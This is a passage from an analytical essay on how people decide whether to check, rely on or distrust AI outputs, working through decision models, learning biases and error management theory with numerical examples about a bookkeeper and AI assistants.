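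*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more generally. A worker decides whether to do a task herself or delegate it to an AI, and how hard to check the AI's output if she delegates. She weighs the chance of success against her own effort. Her employer has more at stake and gives less weight to her effort than she does. Depending on her abilities, her best choice is to do the task herself, to delegate and check, or to delegate without checking. A small difference in how well she detects errors can abruptly change which choice is best for her.

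In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. If the worker can't detect the AI's errors at all, delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. She values success 14 units more than failure, so she loses 1.4 units on average, but she also saves the two units of effort the task would take her. She therefore delegates and gains 0.6 units. The institution values success 26 units more than failure and gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does. When she delegates, it loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and gains 0.6 from her saved effort, a net loss of two units.

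Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, and it requires no mistaken belief about the AI. They also find that a better AI can make matters worse for the institution, because workers who are good at the task but poor at checking may stop doing the task themselves. Time limits can have a similar effect. A worker who no longer has time to do the task by hand, and who is too poor at checking to make it worthwhile, may delegate without checking even though she knows exactly how often the AI fails.

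The paper then considers workers who misjudge the AI. When workers believe it succeeds 70% of the time, rather than the actual 65%, more of them delegate in ways that leave the institution worse off than it would be without AI. When they believe it succeeds only 60% of the time, more of them do the task themselves, so fewer harm the institution by using AI, but fewer help it too.

In the example, the worker's under-trust can help her institution, but it isn't adaptive for her. If she believes the AI succeeds only 60% of the time, she expects delegating to lose her 2.1 units through the lower success rate and save her only two units of effort, so she does the task herself. The institution is then two units better off than if her trust were calibrated, but she is 0.6 units worse off.

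An institution can also improve its results without relying on false beliefs. In the model by Huang and colleagues, when the institution pays workers for observable checking, more of them check, and AI makes the institution worse off in a narrower range of cases. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success has mixed effects, partly because the institution keeps less of that benefit.

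Paying for speed, by contrast, can reward over-trust. Suppose each report takes the bookkeeper 20 minutes apart from checking and repairs, and her employer pays her per report. If the assistant gets 9% of drafts wrong and she checks for the best amount of time, she finishes about 15 reports in an eight-hour day and lets an error through about once every eight days. With tenfold over-trust, she finishes about 24 reports and lets through two errors a day, each of which takes up ten hours of someone's time. If her employer ignores the errors, over-trust raises her pay by about 60%.

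But her higher pay comes from checking less, which she could do without a false belief. If she cares only about pay, she should skip the checks whatever she believes about the assistant, and a calibrated colleague with the same aim would earn at least as much. If she also cares about errors, a calibrated belief lets her weigh them correctly against the extra pay, while over-trust leads her to accept more errors than she would if she knew how many there were. Paying by speed can therefore make over-trusting workers look more productive, and an employer may favour them for it, but it doesn't make the false belief useful to the worker.

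Courts sometimes hold whoever failed to check an AI's output responsible for its errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. They also note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing AI-generated documents with invented citations. The prospect of such a penalty raises c for the lawyer and lowers her break-even error rate, so she should check more than before, even if her belief about the AI's accuracy hasn't changed.

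### Whether people weigh the cost of checking

If people weigh the effort of checking in roughly this way, they should check more when checking is easier or when more is at stake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested this with a maze task in which people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit. Earlier studies had found that explaining an AI's answers didn't stop people from accepting wrong ones. In the maze experiments, which varied the effort and benefits of engaging with the task, explanations did reduce over-reliance in some conditions. The proposed reason is that people decide strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and that some of the explanations in earlier studies hadn't made checking much easier.

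This is important early evidence that people can accept an AI's answer unchecked because they decide that checking isn't worth the effort. But any agreement with a wrong answer is classed as over-reliance, so the results don't show how close people came to the right amount of checking.

Newer research fits the same pattern. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues find that features that make an answer easier to check, such as source citations, reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than general warnings do. Explanations on their own can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In one study they review, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. This makes sense if the students already knew it made mistakes, because the warning didn't help them find any particular one.

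The evidence on stakes is thinner. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how people treat high-stakes and low-stakes content in the same experiment. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the AI, and far fewer measured whether they doubted an answer or tried to check it. When a study records only the final answer, researchers can't tell whether someone checked and missed the error or didn't check at all.

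Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured checking directly in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that got half of them wrong. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted non-AI sources on all six questions, and 63 on none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to consult these sources, and participants were more likely to consult them on questions they thought were hard for the chatbot.

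The model predicts the link with trust, although Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after the task, so using the chatbot may have affected participants' answers. Yazan and colleagues interpret the lack of checking as over-reliance. However, participants earned £12.50 an hour and only 10 pence per question for accuracy. If an answer had an even chance of being wrong, a perfect check would have gained them five pence on average, about 14 seconds' pay. Those who never checked may have over-trusted the chatbot, or they may have decided that a few pence weren't worth the effort. The study varied neither the stakes nor the effort needed to check, so its results can't distinguish these explanations.

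Visiting more non-AI pages also didn't predict greater accuracy, which suggests that much of this checking achieved little. Higher trust predicted better accuracy when the chatbot was right and worse accuracy when it was wrong, with no detectable difference overall. The two effects almost exactly cancelled out partly because the study was designed so that the chatbot was wrong half the time. With a more reliable chatbot, the gains from trust would probably have outweighed the losses.

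Working faster and making more errors doesn't prove over-trust either. Lijo re-examines an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4, an OpenAI model, handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Over-trust would produce this pattern, but calibrated consultants might also have checked very little if a wrong answer in an experiment had almost no consequences for them. Lijo notes that the published data don't show which explanation is correct.

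In the same data, the AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but raised the error rate by 24.5 percentage points, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade-off. They would have reason to object whether the consultants trusted the AI too much or had too little reason to check it.

Huang and colleagues apply their model to a single clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician fully matched the expert diagnosis in 17 cases alone and in 15 with the AI, which cut the average time by about a third. This fits their account of a worker who gives up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

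### When AI advice replaces a person's own research

AI advice may lead a person to investigate less, even if the advice is accurate. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically that this can make her decisions worse even when she knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may have any of three conditions. There is a 30% chance of a mild condition, where treatment brings 1 unit of benefit, a 10% chance of a severe one, where it brings 3, and a 60% chance of one where treatment does 3 units of harm. Not treating always brings zero. Without AI, the doctor does best to order some tests first. Her decisions then bring an average benefit of 0.364, and the tests cost 0.244, leaving a net benefit of 0.120.

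Suppose an AI can tell her with certainty whether the condition is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. If it isn't, there is a one-third chance that the condition is mild and a two-thirds chance that treatment would be harmful. With those odds, further tests are no longer worth their cost, so she sends the patient away, although the third with the mild condition would have benefited from treatment. The average benefit of her decisions falls by about 17.6%, to 0.300. But she no longer spends anything on tests, so her net result rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

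A doctor who wrongly thought the AI was useless would ignore it, order the tests and make better decisions on average. So under-trust would help her patients if they bore none of the cost of the tests, but the doctor, counting that cost, would be much worse off. Changing who pays for the tests would help her patients more than her distrust of the AI would. If she treated every severe case that the AI identified and found every mild case through further tests, the average benefit would be 0.6.

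Chen and colleagues prove that, under the broad class of information costs they study, AI advice can't lower the quality of decisions in this way when there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. With three or more, advice about one distinction can stop a person from investigating another. In a second example, with four categories of case, advice draws attention away from three important categories towards a routine one, although the loss is only about 0.6%. They also show that, where such harm is possible, making advice more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it. These results are theoretical, so they don't show how often the harm occurs in practice.

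In both examples, the advice makes the user better off once she counts the cost of her own research. But Chen and colleagues also give an example, using a different measure of that cost, in which using the advice leaves her worse off than ignoring it, even by her own reckoning. This can happen because the cost of research in the model depends on what she believes when she starts it, so advice that changes her beliefs can raise the cost of later research. Even then, she wouldn't need to under-trust the AI, because she could choose not to read the advice if she knew what it would do to her research costs.

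## Using an AI system to learn how reliable it is

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the AI's error rate, which the bookkeeper usually has to find out herself. She can do that only by checking drafts, which takes time, and she learns little about a system she doesn't use. This contradicts two premises of the argument for calibrated trust, that information takes no time to get and that today's choice doesn't affect what she knows tomorrow. It therefore seems that over-trust could be useful, because someone who expects too much of an AI is more likely to try it.

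### What an accurate estimate takes

In the earlier example, checking stopped being worthwhile once the assistant's error rate fell below about 0.85%. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to be confident that it has. If the assistant gets a share q of drafts wrong, the chance that k drafts in a row have no errors is (1 − q)^k. She can rule out an error rate of q or more with 95% confidence once this chance is down to 5%, which takes

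k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q)

drafts, or roughly 3/q. Lijo calculates that a break-even rate of 0.85% requires 352 checked drafts without a single error. The checks have to be thorough, because a draft with an error she missed would count as clean. At 15 minutes each, long enough to find 95% of errors, the audit takes 88 hours. A good assistant can also easily fail it. If the true error rate is 0.5%, which is low enough to justify not checking, the chance of 352 clean drafts in a row is only about 17%.

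The result can also go out of date, because it applies to one version of the assistant on one kind of draft. The audit takes seven weeks at ten drafts a day, and the vendor might replace the underlying model in the eighth. The old figure would still be some guide to the new version, but a model that is better on most work can be worse on the bookkeeper's reports.

She can choose well without 95% confidence. For any given amount of checking, her expected loss rises in a straight line with the error rate, so the best choice for the next draft depends only on her average estimate of that rate, not on how sure she is of it. If she starts out regarding every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, her average estimate after k clean drafts is 1/(k + 2). This falls to the break-even rate after 116 clean drafts, a third of the number in the audit. After 100 clean drafts, her estimate is just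 under 1%, and she would check each new draft for about 45 seconds. If the true rate is 0.5%, this checking loses her about 20 seconds a draft compared with not checking. The 95% standard makes more sense for someone who must assure others, such as a firm that tells its clients it has good grounds for not checking.

Rough estimates also work well at higher error rates, because small mistakes in them waste little time. Suppose the true rate is 9%. In 100 thorough checks, the bookkeeper will typically find between six and twelve errors. By the formula for the loss from a wrong belief, she loses 28 seconds per draft if she estimates 6%, and 11 seconds if she estimates 12%. Another 300 checks would halve the typical error in her estimate and reduce her average loss from about 20 seconds per draft to about four. If each extra check takes five minutes more than it saves, she would have to use the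 assistant on more than 5,000 drafts before the extra checks saved her time overall.

### Why distrust tends to last

An audit shows the bookkeeper the result of every draft she checks. In ordinary use, people often get selective feedback, which means they learn whether the system was right only after some of their choices. Okamura and Yamada describe how this can trap people, who need new evidence to correct their trust but may get none until they change what they do. A bookkeeper who thinks the assistant is poor at sorting receipts sorts them by hand, so she never sees the receipts it would have sorted correctly.

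Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call a more general version of this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. People and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, so they are biased against any option that at first looks worse than it is. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options, and a new AI system is often both.

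Suppose that 100 bookkeepers each try an AI assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each gives it three tasks and drops it if it gets fewer than two right. About ten of them have bad luck and drop it, believing that it is right a third of the time at best. About 51 see three right answers and overestimate it at first, but they keep using it, see some errors and lower their estimates towards 80%. If everyone who stays eventually learns the true figure, the average belief across all 100 settles near 75%. This is too low, even though none of them was prejudiced against AI, because those who dropped the assistant never saw the later results that would have corrected their underestimates.

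The bias can remain even if people don't give up on the system completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that it remains if they merely use an option less when they think it is worse. The paper also shows that most learners who update correctly by the rules of probability end up underestimating an option's value. *Hot Stove Effect*, his summary of this research, extends the explanation to trust between people. Someone who wrongly thinks others are untrustworthy avoids them and never finds out otherwise. Friends and employers can break the pattern by exposing people to things they would have avoided. A manager who makes everyone use the assistant for a month would have the same effect, without anyone having to over-trust it.

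Denrell and March also suggest that learning badly can be useful. People who learn slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory are less likely to reject a good option because of a few bad results, but more likely to persist with a poor one. Continuing to trust an AI system after poor early results involves the same trade-off, and whether it helps depends on how many of the systems that disappoint at first are actually good.

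Users who over-trust an AI system correct their trust only if they notice its errors. In the pothole experiment, the accuracy of the drone's automatic inspection fell from 90% to 50% when a simulated thunderstorm began. People who inspected the images themselves were right more than 80% of the time. Participants who relied on the drone saw its finding beside an image of the road for three seconds, but weren't told whether the finding was right. In the group that got no warnings, the share of manual inspections rose only from 15% to 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another group, people who kept relying on the drone saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea", and the share of manual inspections rose from 17% to 63%.

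The warned group then got 72% of inspections right in bad weather, compared with 60% for the unwarned group, but accuracy didn't differ significantly across the groups. The warned group did significantly better on a separate measure of how well people told damaged roads from sound ones. Some participants may have stayed with the automatic inspection because it was quicker and they had a time limit. Okamura and Yamada also think the unwarned group might have adapted in a longer experiment. So the study shows that over-trust can last through several minutes of use, but not that it would last for months.

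When errors are easy to see, trust can fall fast. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) reviews evidence that people often assume a machine is perfect until they have seen it work. Once it makes an error, they lose that blind faith, although better performance can restore some trust. *Believing or doubting*, published by France's data protection authority (CNIL), describes a harsher reaction. In the research it reviews, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes tended to switch to human advice, even when the humans made up to twice as many errors. Initial over-trust may get people to try an AI system, but it can also lead to disappointment that makes them stop using it too soon.

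### A supervisor who may never find out

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that someone supervising a machine may never learn how good it is, however long they supervise it.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a doctor who repeatedly decides whether to order a biopsy. For each patient, she forms her own judgment, sees the machine's recommendation, and orders the biopsy if the two together make the chance of disease high enough. The machine is either better or worse than she is. She knows how accurate each type would be, but not which type she has. She finds out whether the machine was right, and updates her belief about which type it is, only when she orders the biopsy. The paper calls this "verification bias".

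If the machine is better and the disease is rare enough, the doctor never makes up her mind about how reliable the machine is. For example, suppose a better machine flags 95% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a worse machine flags 70% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Suppose also that the doctor correctly judges 85% of ill patients and 85% of healthy ones, that one patient in ten is ill, and that she orders a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is at least 10%.

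While she trusts the machine, she orders biopsies for the patients it flags. Each confirmed illness multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 95/70, or about 1.36, and each false alarm halves them. For every 1,000 patients, the better machine leads to 95 confirmed illnesses and 90 false alarms. The false alarms lower the odds more than the confirmed illnesses raise them, so she loses confidence in it. The 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared don't count in its favour, because she never ordered biopsies for them.

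Once she relies on her own judgment, she orders biopsies for some patients the machine would have cleared, and the results often show that the machine was right. Her confidence in the machine rises until she follows it again, and then its false alarms lower her confidence.

When the disease is common, she can overrate a machine that is less accurate than she is. Most of the patients it flags are ill, and while she follows it she doesn't see the ill patients it misses. If it happens to do well in the early cases, her opinion of it keeps rising, and she may settle permanently on the belief that it is better than her own judgment. If it does badly in those cases, she returns to her own judgment and learns that the machine is less accurate.

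Selective feedback alone doesn't cause these failures. In their online appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the doctor always learns which machine she has if she sees the outcome for every patient, or if she sees only the biopsy results but draws the right conclusions from the other cases. In the example, the better machine flags 185 patients in 1,000 and the worse one flags 250, so she could tell them apart by counting flagged patients. She goes wrong because she treats cases without a biopsy as uninformative. If she gives them some weight but too little, the failures can still occur.

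De Véricourt and Gurkan also examine what happens if the doctor starts out mistrusting the machine. They model mistrust in two ways, with different results. In the first, she gives her own judgment extra weight when she combines it with the machine's. Unless that weight is so great that the machine's type no longer affects her decisions, the long-run pattern stays the same. She remains undecided about a better machine when the disease is rare, and comes to trust it when the disease is common. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from the business school where both researchers work, concludes that people who keep overriding an algorithm may simply have had no chance to learn how reliable it is, and don't necessarily have a deep-seated mistrust of it.

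In the second version, the doctor overreacts to the machine's errors, treating each one as stronger evidence against it than it is. A strong overreaction can make her reject a better machine for good, but a mild one doesn't. A strong enough overreaction also guarantees that she eventually rejects a worse machine, which a doctor without this bias might keep. So this kind of mistrust can be useful to someone who has a worse machine and ignores unverified cases. But the doctor doesn't know whether her machine is better or worse, and if she did, she wouldn't need the bias.

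The model is purely theoretical, so it doesn't establish how many doctors reason this way, but it shows that a long record of supervising an AI system is weak evidence that the supervisor's trust is accurate. Which outcomes she saw and how she interpreted the cases she couldn't verify matter more.

### Trying the AI first

Suppose the bookkeeper has 20 similar tasks to do. She succeeds at 70% of them by hand. The AI is equally likely to be a good one that succeeds 90% of the time or a poor one that succeeds 40%. If she uses it for one task and checks the work closely, she will know which it is. Assume for now that the check takes no time.

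Her accurate estimate of the AI's reliability is 65%, halfway between 90% and 40%. That is lower than her own reliability of 70%, so the AI looks like the worse choice for the first task.

| What she does | Expected successes in 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| Never tries the AI | 14 |
| Uses the AI throughout, whatever happens | 13 |
| Uses and checks the AI once, then picks the better option | 15.85 |

The last figure is the sum of 0.65 for the first task and 0.8 for each of the other 19. After the trial she is equally likely to use a 90% reliable AI or to work by hand at 70%, which averages 80%.

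A short-sighted user, who thinks only about the next task, does badly with accurate trust. She sees that 65% is less than 70%, so she never tries the AI and gets 14. If she over-trusted it, believing it was right 75% of the time, she would try it. She would then get 15.85 if she revised her opinion based on the result, but 13 if she kept her high opinion whatever she saw, which is less than the 14 she gets without the AI. So over-trust helps her only if she gives it up when the evidence goes against it.

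A forward-looking user would try the AI even without the false belief. She knows that using it instead of working by hand lowers her expected successes by 0.05 on the first task, but that what she learns will raise them by an average of 0.1 on each later task, so she would try it even if she had only two tasks. This is exploration, which means using an option that looks worse now in order to learn whether it is better. A calibrated user could deliberately choose any sequence of trials that an over-trusting user makes by mistake, so over-trust can't give better results than calibrated trust combined with foresight. Over-trust helps the short-sighted user because it happens to counteract her neglect of the future.

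The bookkeeper may be able to learn about the AI without relying on it. She could do the first task by hand, have the AI do it too, and check the AI's version. Her expected total would be 15.9, slightly more than if she had relied on the AI, though she would spend extra time on the first task. Similarly, in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor who always follows her own judgment but compares the machine's recommendations with her biopsy results eventually learns which machine she has. So people who under-trust a system can still learn how reliable it is if they keep looking at what it produces.

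One trial rarely shows how reliable an AI is, so suppose instead that each check shows only whether that particular answer was right. The bookkeeper tries the AI once, then keeps using it as long as her estimate of its reliability is at least 70%. If the first answer is wrong, her estimate falls from 65% to 47% and she stops. If it is right, her estimate rises to 75% and she continues. Over 20 tasks, she averages about 15.2 successes. She almost never keeps the poor AI to the end, but she abandons the good one about 31% of the time. This is the hot stove effect again, even though she updates her estimate correctly after every answer.

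A little initial over-trust reduces the effect. If a short-sighted user starts out thinking there is a 75% chance the AI is the good one, she tries it unprompted, tolerates slightly more errors, and averages about 15.3. But a forward-looking user with accurate beliefs would also be patient. After two right answers and one wrong one, her estimate is 63%, and with 17 tasks left she would still find another trial worthwhile.

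All this assumes that she checks whether the AI's answers are right. If she doesn't, her estimate stays at 65%, and using the AI throughout gives her only 13 successes. She still learns of some errors when someone else notices them, such as a client who complains, but often late.

This is a serious weakness in the case for over-trust as a way to learn. Over-trust tends to reduce checking, as in Lijo's model, so a user who over-trusts the AI enough to try it may never collect the evidence that would make using it worthwhile. To benefit, she would have to be optimistic enough to try it but still doubtful enough to check its work.

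### Learning more from successes than from failures

Biased learning can also help in a way that doesn't depend on trying new options. Psychologists often model learning from experience with an estimate that moves a little towards each new result. The learning rate determines how far it moves. Cazé and van der Meer showed in 2013 that a person may choose better if her learning rate is higher for good surprises than for bad ones, even though she will come to overestimate how often things go well.

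Suppose an option succeeds with probability p, and the learner's rates are a for successes and b for failures. A success raises her estimate Q by a(1 − Q) on average, and a failure lowers it by bQ. The estimate settles where the two balance, at

Q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a and b are equal, Q equals p and the learner is calibrated. Suppose the tasks are very hard, so that the AI succeeds at 20% of them and the bookkeeper at 10%. If she learns four times as much from successes as from failures, her estimates settle around 50% for the AI and 31% for herself. Both estimates are much too high, but the gap between them is about 19 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 10.

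The wider gap makes no difference if she always picks the option with the higher estimate, but it helps if she chooses inconsistently, as people often do when options look similar. In a standard model of noisy choice with moderate noise, she picks the AI 73% of the time with accurate estimates and 87% with the inflated ones, which raises her success rate from 17.3% to 18.7%. Her success rate would be 20% if she consistently acted on accurate estimates.

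The same bias hurts her choices on easy tasks. If the AI succeeds on 90% of tasks and the bookkeeper on 80%, her estimates become 97% and 94%, and the narrower gap leads her to pick the AI only 58% of the time, down from 73%. Here she would do better to learn more from failures than from successes. Which bias helps depends on how often both options succeed, so she would need to know roughly how often they do before choosing which bias to adopt.

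Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) found a bias that helps in a wider range of settings. In their simulations, the learner updated more after good results from the option she chose and after bad results from the one she passed over, a form of confirmation bias. She earned more than an unbiased learner in many settings, and her advantage was greatest when choices were noisy. On average, the bias made her overestimate good options and underestimate poor ones, so noise was less likely to make her choose the wrong one. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* reports that research over the past decade has found such benefits for individuals, and it examines whether groups benefit too.

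In these results, learners with false beliefs do better than learners with accurate ones. This doesn't contradict the argument for calibrated trust, because that argument assumes people reliably pick the best option given their beliefs, and these learners don't. The results also don't favour over-trust in AI as such. If the bookkeeper is better than the AI, a helpful exaggeration makes the AI look worse than it is. The full version of the confirmation bias also requires feedback on the option she didn't choose, which she doesn't get if she works by hand and ignores the AI.

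The benefits also depend on how stable the system is. In the simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, learning less from bad surprises tended to earn more when the odds stayed the same. When the odds changed, it was better to learn faster, especially from bad surprises, probably because a sudden run of them is the first sign that a good option has turned bad. A user who has learned to ignore occasional errors from a familiar assistant would be slow to notice that an update had made it worse.

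People seem to learn unequally from good and bad outcomes, but studies differ on which has more influence. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports that participants learned more from outcomes that reflected well on their own choices, in every task condition. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites similar findings for humans and some animals, but also research in which bad experiences led to faster learning and longer memories. It adds that people who learn more from bad surprises tend to become averse to risk. The evidence from simple choice tasks without AI on balance suggests that people learn more from good outcomes, while the studies of people who dropped an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes suggest the opposite. Neither kind of study shows that people adopt whichever bias would serve them best with a particular AI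 system.

### Checking less after a run of successes

A user who has seen many good results can check less without over-trusting the system. Han, Perret and Powers study this strategy in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), using evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population. Two players meet repeatedly, and each can cooperate or cheat. Checking what the other player did takes some effort. A trust-based player checks every round until the other has cooperated for a set number of rounds. She then checks only occasionally, and stops cooperating if she catches the other cheating.

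When checking takes enough effort, this strategy can outcompete tit-for-tat, which checks every round and copies the other player's last move. Han, Perret and Powers argue that people should use this strategy more with intelligent machines than with one another, because a machine's actions are harder to see than a person's.

"Trust" in this model means checking less often, as it does in the later paper *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025). This is a kind of reliance rather than a belief, so the strategy doesn't require anyone to overestimate the other player. After a long run of successes, an accurate estimate of the other player's reliability is also higher, and further checks are less likely to find a problem. The game may exaggerate the danger of checking less, since a human partner may behave worse when nobody is looking, while the bookkeeper's assistant makes errors at the same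 rate whether or not she checks.

Occasional checks are still valuable because the assistant can change. Suppose the bookkeeper now thoroughly checks only a random one in ten drafts, and an update makes the assistant worse. An average of nine errors will get through before she catches the first one, whatever the new error rate, because each error has a one-in-ten chance of being in a draft she checks. A higher error rate only makes the nine errors arrive sooner. At ten hours each, they would take 90 hours to undo. Checking one draft in five would reduce the average to four errors, or 40 hours, but would double the time she spends on checks while nothing is wrong. If the vendor announces its updates, she can do better than either by checking every draft for a while after each update and then returning to occasional checks.

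## Unequal costs of error and cautious beliefs

When someone can't check an AI's answer, she has to accept or reject it, and the two mistakes often do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant suggests tax deductions that her clients could claim. If she accepts a wrong suggestion, the client pays a penalty, whereas rejecting a right one only means the client misses a small saving. It might therefore seem safer for her to believe the assistant is less reliable than it is, and a well-known theory in evolutionary psychology seems to support this.

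### Error management theory

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced error management theory in 2000 to explain why people's judgments go wrong in predictable directions. Haselton and Buss (2003) wrote that some of these biases "should not be viewed as flaws at all". A person can believe something false (a false positive) or fail to believe something true (a false negative). If one error did more harm than the other throughout human evolution, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one, even if they make more errors in total. Engineers similarly design smoke alarms to risk going off for burnt toast, which is a nuisance, rather than miss a fire, which can kill people.

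Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), work through the case of an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Suppose there are nine sticks for every snake, that moving away from a stick wastes one unit of energy, and that staying near a snake loses 50 units. The animal does best to move away whenever

P(what it sees | snake) / P(what it sees | stick) > (9 × 1) / (1 × 50) = 0.18.

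So it should move away even from an object whose appearance is over five times more likely for a stick than for a snake. Sticks are also nine times as common, so the chance that such an object is a snake is only about 2%.

The same reasoning can favour optimism. Haselton and Nettle argue that when failure would lose little compared with what success would gain, an unrealistically hopeful belief is better than an unbiased one, because it gets people to try. In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues found similar arguments in research on foraging animals, immune systems and states judging their enemies' intentions. They expect such biases to be the norm, because two errors almost never do exactly the same harm.

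By this argument, a user who underestimates an AI system will reject more of its right answers and accept fewer of its wrong ones. Under-trust should therefore benefit her whenever accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### Why a cautious choice doesn't need a cautious belief

McKay and Efferson, in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010), object that the argument confuses two kinds of bias. A person's behaviour is biased if she makes one kind of error more often than the other, and her beliefs are biased if they depart systematically from what the evidence supports by the rules of probability. Unequal costs are a good reason for biased behaviour, but they don't by themselves justify biased beliefs. McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition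 were true". By that definition, an animal that jumps away from a stick believes the stick is a snake, although it might have jumped because even a 2% chance of a snake was too high.

Suppose that each right deduction saves the client £100, that each wrong one loses £900 in penalties and fees, and that rejecting a suggestion changes nothing. Accepting a wrong suggestion is then nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. If p is the chance that a suggestion is right, accepting it is worthwhile when 100p is more than 900(1 − p), which means when p is above 90%. In general, if accepting a wrong output costs C and rejecting a right one costs c, the decision threshold is

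C / (C + c).

If the assistant is right 85% of the time and the bookkeeper knows it, she rejects its suggestions. Out of 100, she turns down 85 good ones to avoid 15 bad ones, because accepting them all would gain the clients £8,500 and lose them £13,500. Her belief about the assistant is accurate, but her threshold for accepting its suggestions is high, so her behaviour looks like deep distrust. She would do the same if she believed the assistant was only 60% reliable.

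A false belief can easily make things worse. Suppose the assistant improves to 95% accuracy, so that accepting its suggestions gains an average of £50 each. If the bookkeeper lowers her estimate to 85% because penalties are so expensive, she rejects every suggestion and her clients miss out on that average gain each time. She has counted the penalties twice, once in her threshold for accepting suggestions and again in her estimate of the assistant's accuracy.

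McKay and Efferson also show that small differences in harm between the two errors have large effects. If wrongly trusting the AI's answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a person should reject the answer once she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If wrongly trusting it is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and if it is nine times as bad, to 10%. Raising the ratio from nine to 19 lowers the threshold only to 5%. A user can therefore have good reason to reject mostly correct advice even when an error wouldn't be catastrophic.

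This makes it hard to infer what people believe from their caution. In a second model, McKay and Efferson show that a person may avoid the more harmful error because she thinks the danger is more likely, because she thinks the error would do more harm, or because she is more confident that the two errors differ in harm at all. Infinitely many combinations of the three would lead to the same choice. So a researcher who sees the bookkeeper reject 85 correct suggestions can't conclude that she under-trusts the assistant without knowing how harmful she thinks each error would be.

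### When a biased belief could still help

McKay and Efferson accept that a biased belief can be useful if something prevents a creature from forming accurate ones, for example if the necessary brain circuits would use too much energy. But they point out that error management theory needs this extra assumption, which Haselton and Nettle don't mention. For example, people hear approaching sounds as nearer than they are, which Haselton and Nettle explain by the danger of preparing too late. McKay and Efferson reply that judging the arrival time accurately and preparing early would be better still. Hearing the sound as too close is useful only to a creature that can't judge the time accurately and would otherwise be as likely to prepare too late as too early.

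Johnson and colleagues, who include Haselton, largely accept the point, agreeing that a creature that could estimate costs and probabilities accurately could manage its errors through cautious actions alone. To supply the missing assumption, they suggest that a biased belief might take less energy, allow faster responses or be easier to evolve from an existing brain. A bias that works fairly well might also persist because every small step towards something better would first make the animal worse off. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, agree that biased beliefs can be optimal, but think the theory needs a closer analysis of the mechanisms that constrain behaviour. Without one, researchers can explain almost any bias by supposing that a better alternative was unavailable.

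The clearest case is a user who can't change her threshold for accepting suggestions. Suppose she accepts any suggestion that she thinks is more likely right than wrong, however bad a mistake would be. Her threshold is then 50% when it should be 90%. A false belief can make up for this if it makes a suggestion that is 90% likely to be right seem only 50% likely. To do that, it has to divide the odds by nine, from nine to one down to even. An assistant that is right 85% of the time then seems 39% reliable to her, and one that is right 95% of the time seems 68% reliable.

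The table compares four users on three jobs, each with 100 suggestions. A right suggestion gains £100 in every job.

| User | 85% reliable, £900 lost per error | 95% reliable, £900 lost per error | 85% reliable, £100 lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, threshold set by the costs | £0 (rejects) | +£5,000 (accepts) | +£7,000 (accepts) |
| Accurate belief, threshold stuck at 50% | −£5,000 (accepts) | +£5,000 (accepts) | +£7,000 (accepts) |
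| Odds cut ninefold, threshold stuck at 50% | £0 (rejects) | +£5,000 (accepts) | £0 (rejects) |
| Odds cut ninefold, threshold set by the costs | £0 (rejects) | £0 (rejects) | £0 (rejects) |

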